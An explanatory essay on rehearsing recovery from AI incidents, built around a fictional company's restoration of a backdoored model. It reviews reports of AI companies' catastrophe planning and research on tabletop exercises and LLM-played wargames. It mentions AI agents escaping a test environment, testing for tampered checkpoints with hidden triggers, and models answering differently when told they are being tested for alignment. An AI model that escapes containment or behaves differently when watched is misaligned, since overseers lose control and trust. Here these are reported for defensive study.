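| An engineer saved the clean checkpoint with 20 minutes to spare, only because he remembered the deletion rule | The storage lead keeps daily copies for 122 days where the training staff can't delete them, by 31 January | With that engineer absent, a colleague loads a copy from a date the white cell picks, within an hour |
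| The research team took 5 hours to give up the spare machines, so restoration took 39 hours | The chief executive lets the incident commander take them at once, by 15 January | After an unannounced call one evening, the machines are free within 30 minutes |
| Even without that delay, testing would have taken too long | The testing lead splits the tests across twice as many machines, by 28 February | In a full timed restoration, a tested model is ready within 24 hours |
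| Managers argued for 90 minutes about reopening early | The release manager writes a rule on when to use the older model, by 15 January | Different managers face the same decision and apply the rule within 10 minutes |
| Staff handled letters in order of arrival, so urgent ones waited behind leaflets | The customer lead agrees priorities with the hospitals, by 31 March | With a third of a test system switched off, no urgent letter waits more than an hour |

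The full restoration is the most demanding retest because it occupies staff and machines for a day, but it is the only one that can show whether the repairs work together. For example, the storage lead might have moved the checkpoints to storage that takes six hours to copy from. He would pass his own retest if the white cell happened to pick a copy that was still on a fast disk, but the full restoration would take 28 hours instead of 22.

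Restoring the service within 24 hours achieves little if the tests can't detect a tampered model. The white cell should therefore give the testers a mixture of clean and tampered copies, with a different trigger in each tampered copy, and count both the backdoors they miss and the clean copies they reject. The mixture needs a fair number of tampered copies, because tests that miss 30 per cent of backdoors would still catch all of them about 17 per cent of the time with five tampered copies, but only about 3 per cent of the time with ten. The triggers should also be new to the testers, who will certainly check the drug from the first exercise.

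## AI companies' private exercises and the evidence that exercises work

Tolkwell is fictional, so its failures can be described frankly. Real AI companies also hold exercises but publish very little about them, and the fullest recent account is a news report about the companies' political planning. Research on other organisations' exercises gives some idea of whether rehearsing helps, though most of it measures what participants thought of the exercise.

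### What the AI companies rehearse

According to an Axios report, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately working through what would follow a catastrophe caused by AI. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water. It could start with AI agents escaping from a company's test environment, as OpenAI's did in July, or with a person misusing an available model. In both cases, AI would be the means of attack, and the main damage would be to other people's systems.

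Nearly all the details in Curi's report are political. The planners assume that Democrats would gain strength in the November 2026 elections and move fast to shut AI down. They also expect Congress to find the subject difficult, and they think slowing the construction of AI infrastructure could damage a fragile economy. Curi writes that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and that executives hope to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. She does not mention anyone practising how to restore a service, check a model or replace credentials.

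This may be because the engineers who would rebuild a cluster seldom talk to political reporters. OpenAI told Axios that it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable and that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which sounds like a tabletop exercise. Anthropic declined to comment. It had earlier made a more technical commitment in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. It promised to write procedures for incidents such as a security breach involving model weights, and to run exercises on them. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and the promise is not evidence of how any exercises went.

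Even the political scenario involves recovery. If the government ordered every large model switched off after an attack, it would need a rule for switching them back on, as would the ministers in RAND's FlowGPT scenario. A company that had prepared only its arguments for Congress would have little to offer at that point, whereas practice in showing that a model is clean would at least let it propose a test. This may become a practical question. Curi reports that a compulsory "kill switch" for advanced AI has support from both parties and some of the industry, although experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems.

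### Preparation or persuasion

In *The Day After 2*, an essay in his newsletter on AI, Lawson (2026) argues that the companies are repeating a script he has watched American cybersecurity debates follow for thirty years. In that script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards, unless the story frightens politicians into acting sooner. Journalists then treat the worries of important people as evidence of the danger. Lawson traces the script through RAND's "Day After" games of the 1990s and later exercises and films such as Eligible Receiver, Cyber ShockWave and American Blackout. He compares the companies' scenarios to corporate research that doubles as marketing, with members of Congress as the audience.

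One of Lawson's examples is a 1996 RAND study with a scenario in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. The United States is now at war with Iran, and Lawson judges that cyberattacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses. The damage to Amazon's data centres supports his view, because drones caused it. Choosing the wrong weapon is a serious failure in a forecast but matters less in a rehearsal, because a company that had practised losing a whole cloud region, whatever the cause, would also have been ready for the drones.

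Lawson sees some value in exercises. He agrees with Eisenhower that planning is indispensable even if the plans prove useless, and he acknowledges that political scientists have been making wargaming more systematic.

He is probably right about the purpose of the political planning, because Curi's report also describes Congress as the main audience for it. He has much less evidence about any technical drills, since he relies on the same report. The failed predictions of the past thirty years are also weak evidence about AI agents, which could not have broken into Hugging Face on their own a few years ago. But the July intrusion was far smaller than a national loss of power and water, so it doesn't confirm the executives' scenario either.

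A better defence of exercises is that they uncover mundane faults. Ian West and Keith Gologorsky write in *Train as you fight* (2026), a CyberScoop commentary on government security teams, that exercises exposed gaps in their own reporting procedures. The documented workflow left out colleagues and outside contacts whom the team would have needed in a real attack. They suggest checking similar details elsewhere, such as whether the call-in list is up to date. Findings like these are hard to explain as marketing because they are unlikely to alarm lawmakers.

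West and Gologorsky want training to be as realistic as possible, though they don't think teams need an exact replica of their network. Other specialists put less weight on realism. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes a survey Epstein co-wrote with Wallace and others, in which 16 exercise experts reached consensus on 29 of 40 features of a crisis exercise. They prioritized clear objectives, good facilitation and a proper debriefing, but did not call realism essential. That may be sound advice for teaching people to work together, but it applies less well to testing whether a backup loads.

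### What the research measures

Most of the evidence that exercises work consists of participants' and instructors' opinions. People can enjoy an exercise without learning anything, and what they do learn may not help them recover faster from a real attack.

The 2024 review by Vykopal and colleagues covers research on tabletop exercises in computing. Many of the same researchers then ran their own exercises on a web platform that delivers injects and records each team's actions. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and summarises Kävrestad and colleagues' study of ransomware exercises.

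| Study | Design | Sample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vykopal and colleagues, 2024 | Review of published papers | 14 papers, chosen from 140 | Three papers deal with assessing participants, and six with evaluating the exercise |
| Vykopal and colleagues, 2026 | Questionnaires after each exercise, and focus groups with instructors | 25 exercises, 743 trainees, 8 instructors | Instructors saw better engagement and teamwork, and trainees wanted longer debriefings |
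| Kävrestad and colleagues | Six exercises of 20 to 70 minutes | 90 decision-makers | Participants found them valuable but too short |

None of the six papers that evaluated an exercise reported using a specific research method. They relied on discussions, surveys and counts of what trainees did. But the review searched only one database, for computing and engineering papers up to July 2023, and it left out exercises that organisations used only to test their systems. It also mentions a survey of tabletop exercises in nursing education that reported gains in knowledge, so evidence of learning may be better in medicine.

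The 2026 study is much larger, but some of its 743 trainees were probably counted more than once. Four of its exercises ran in the same cybersecurity course over two years, and each had 109 to 113 trainees in total. If the same students took part in all four, the study reached about 410 people. Most were undergraduates, and 11 of the 25 exercises were about a lost mobile device, which is very different from restoring a poisoned model.

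Vykopal and colleagues conclude that engagement and teamwork improved, but they had no comparison group that learned the same material another way. They also developed the platform, so they had some reason to hope it would succeed. The platform's records could provide better evidence than the questionnaires. The platform logs when each team reaches set points in the scenario, and instructors can compare the same trainees across several exercises.

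West and Gologorsky propose a similar before-and-after measure. In their invented example, an analyst completes a technical task with 50 per cent accuracy in four hours, and 24 days later completes a comparable task with 75 per cent accuracy in three hours. The analyst may have improved because the training worked, because the second task was easier, or because the software had become familiar. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving half the analysts the tasks in the opposite order, and by testing another group that had no training between the tasks.

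A trial of whether exercises speed up recovery would need many teams. Suppose that untrained teams take 10 hours on average to restore a service, with a standard deviation of 4 hours, and that training cuts the average by 2 hours. Researchers would need about 63 trained and 63 untrained teams to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Locked Shields had 16 teams in 2026, and if researchers split that many into two groups of eight, they could reliably detect only a reduction of at least about six hours.

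Real incidents are even harder to learn from, because the companies that hold the most exercises probably also have more engineers and better backups. They would tend to recover faster even if the exercises did nothing. None of the studies in the table tracked how its participants performed in a real incident.

A company can check whether each repair worked without a large trial, by retesting it as Tolkwell would. Kathy Hsu recommends this in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), since a closed repair ticket proves only that somebody did the work. The evidence that exercises can find faults is much stronger than the evidence that they improve people's performance.

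### How an exercise can mislead

An exercise's organisers can decide its result in advance. The best-known case is Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise that cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy force. He sent orders by motorcycle courier, which the American side could not intercept, and then launched a surprise attack that sank 16 warships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what his forces could do, and he stepped down in protest. The organisers had a practical reason to restart, because thousands of troops had assembled to try out new methods and needed the exercise to continue. But the later American victory was poor evidence that those methods worked.

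One remedy comes from Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming specialist whose work Epstein draws on. He argues that the people who rule on outcomes are the most powerful players in a game, and that analysts should study their behaviour as they study everyone else's. In a recovery exercise, the white cell could log each time it steps in and report separately how far the players got without help. The software platform in the 2026 study can also branch a scenario in response to decisions, so a team that shuts down a service early faces different consequences from one that waits.

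Organisers also build their own assumptions into an exercise without noticing. Vykopal and colleagues found that an exercise could stall because trainees missed a step its designer thought obvious. They also found that designers who skipped the research tended to choose topics based on their own interests rather than gaps in the trainees' knowledge. Epstein collects several remedies from military handbooks: recording the reasons for each ruling, rotating the referees, and comparing the results of different methods of ruling.

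Another remedy, from the wargame designer Tom Mouat, is to have everyone estimate the odds independently and reveal their answers at the same time. The organisers use the median and record the spread. If five engineers put the chance that a backup will load at 90, 90, 80, 80 and 20 per cent, the median is 80. The engineer who answered 20 may be the only one who has tried loading it, so the organisers should ask about that answer before they continue.

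The people who would make the decisions in a real attack are often absent from exercises. Hays and White (2024) write in *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* that planners of a large tabletop want lawyers, engineers, communications staff and at least one senior executive in the room, and that some organisations find this nearly impossible to arrange. A stand-in for the chief executive may then approve a shutdown in two minutes when the real one might have taken a day. Hsu recommends including the people responsible for a service whenever the response could interrupt it, and would count it as a finding if a responder can't reach anyone with the authority to act. An organiser who can't get the chief executive into the room can still phone her during the exercise and time how long she takes to answer.

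Organisations rarely publish what went wrong, so the public record looks better than the reality. Suppose that 20 companies test their recovery and 12 succeed. If all 12 publish but only two of the eight that fail do, readers see 12 successes out of 14, or 86 per cent, when the true rate is 60 per cent. FedScoop's commentary proposes reports that state which systems the organisers tested, when they tested them and what they left out, with partners agreeing on how much detail they can safely share. The partners should also agree beforehand on what counts as success, because one team may be satisfied with an alert while another expects containment.

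### Exercises that language models play or run

Cost is the main reason to use a language model for these exercises. Hays and White report that an outside firm typically charges $30,000 to $50,000 for a tabletop exercise, and that CISA's planning material suggests at least three months of preparation. They propose "micro-tabletops", in which one engineer works through an attack with a chatbot as often as once a week. This could help the engineer spot gaps in one system. It doesn't depend on executives attending, but it therefore can't test whether they would approve a shutdown.

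A language model can also replace the players. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced Snow Globe, free software in which models or people can write a scenario, play the roles and rule on outcomes. Hogan and Brennen tried it on a tabletop exercise about an AI incident, with one model playing the whole group. The exercise took less than a minute, while a small group of people might need 20 minutes or more. The software can run on a gaming laptop, so an organisation need not send a description of its weaknesses to an outside company.

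Hogan and Brennen also simulated a crisis between two invented countries, 20 times for each combination of leaders. War broke out in one run when both leaders had instructions to avoid it at all costs, in four when one was a hawk, and in 14 when both were. They see this as a sign of realism, though they warn against trusting the exact frequencies. The evidence for realism is weak, because the hawks had instructions to pursue their goals even if that meant starting a war, so the result mainly shows that the model followed its instructions.

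Later systems come closer to cyber recovery. *AutoBnB-RAG* (2025) has teams of language models play *Backdoors & Breaches*, a card game about responding to cyberattacks, and lets them look up technical documents or accounts of past incidents. Its tests include simulations of three real breaches, based on public disclosures. A model may do well on these partly because its training data included the same disclosures. *AgentBnB* (2025) turns the game into a browser exercise with AI agents and an assistant that offers help. This seems a better use of the technology for preparing people, since a person still takes part.

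It is doubtful that the models decide as people would. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and choices as business students in four simulations of political crises and a wildfire. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, which only three of the simulations had, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Each decision had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students' choices about 17 to 33 per cent of the time, and the models' second-round agreement was hardly better than chance. The models' choices may still have been good, because the students were not experts.

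Language models don't differ from human players in one consistent direction, so organisers can't simply correct for the differences. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which had models play nuclear crises, an earlier study found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts, but the explanations that Solopova and colleagues collected emphasise cooperation and stability. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland without human players for comparison, cautions that such results show what a model has learned about how leaders are expected to behave.

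Small changes in wording can also change how models respond. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence saying they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3. All 20 models became less willing, and most gave less weight to the chance of success. Nobody knows whether the words "this is an exercise" would have a similar effect on a model playing an incident commander. Organisers could find out by running the same scenario with and without those words.

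Epstein tested whether a model referees consistently, using an exercise based on the Hugging Face intrusion. The exercise is about what investigators could prove afterwards, so it doesn't measure recovery. For each action, a player states the odds of success, the referee turns them into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decides whether the action succeeds. Epstein kept the same 378 actions and dice rolls and changed only the referee. Running the model again changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes when it could adjust a number from the rulebook, and 14 to 16 per cent when it chose the number freely.

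These changes can partly cancel out in the totals. A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8, because 24 of the reversals went one way and 16 the other. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings. If each has a 15 per cent chance of changing on a second run, independently of the others, at least one will change about 91 per cent of the time. Epstein wants organisers to publish how often a referee disagrees with itself and how many rulings lie behind each conclusion. His test can't show which rulings were correct, so it wouldn't detect a mistake that a referee makes every time.

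Models are safer as writers, as long as they can't change the facts. *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a system that stores an incident's details as structured data and lets a language model write only selected text. This would matter in Tolkwell's exercise, where the right choice between two checkpoints depends on a difference of three hours. If a model changed one of the times while polishing an email, the players could choose correctly and still fail. Vykopal and colleagues also found AI useful for rewriting emails and producing variations, but not for deciding what an exercise should achieve.

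A recovery exercise can use language models this way and leave the referee much less to decide. At Tolkwell, a model could write the hospitals' complaints and answer routine questions while engineers load a real checkpoint on isolated machines. Software would record when the checkpoint loads and which tests it passes, so no person or model would have to guess how long the restoration would take.
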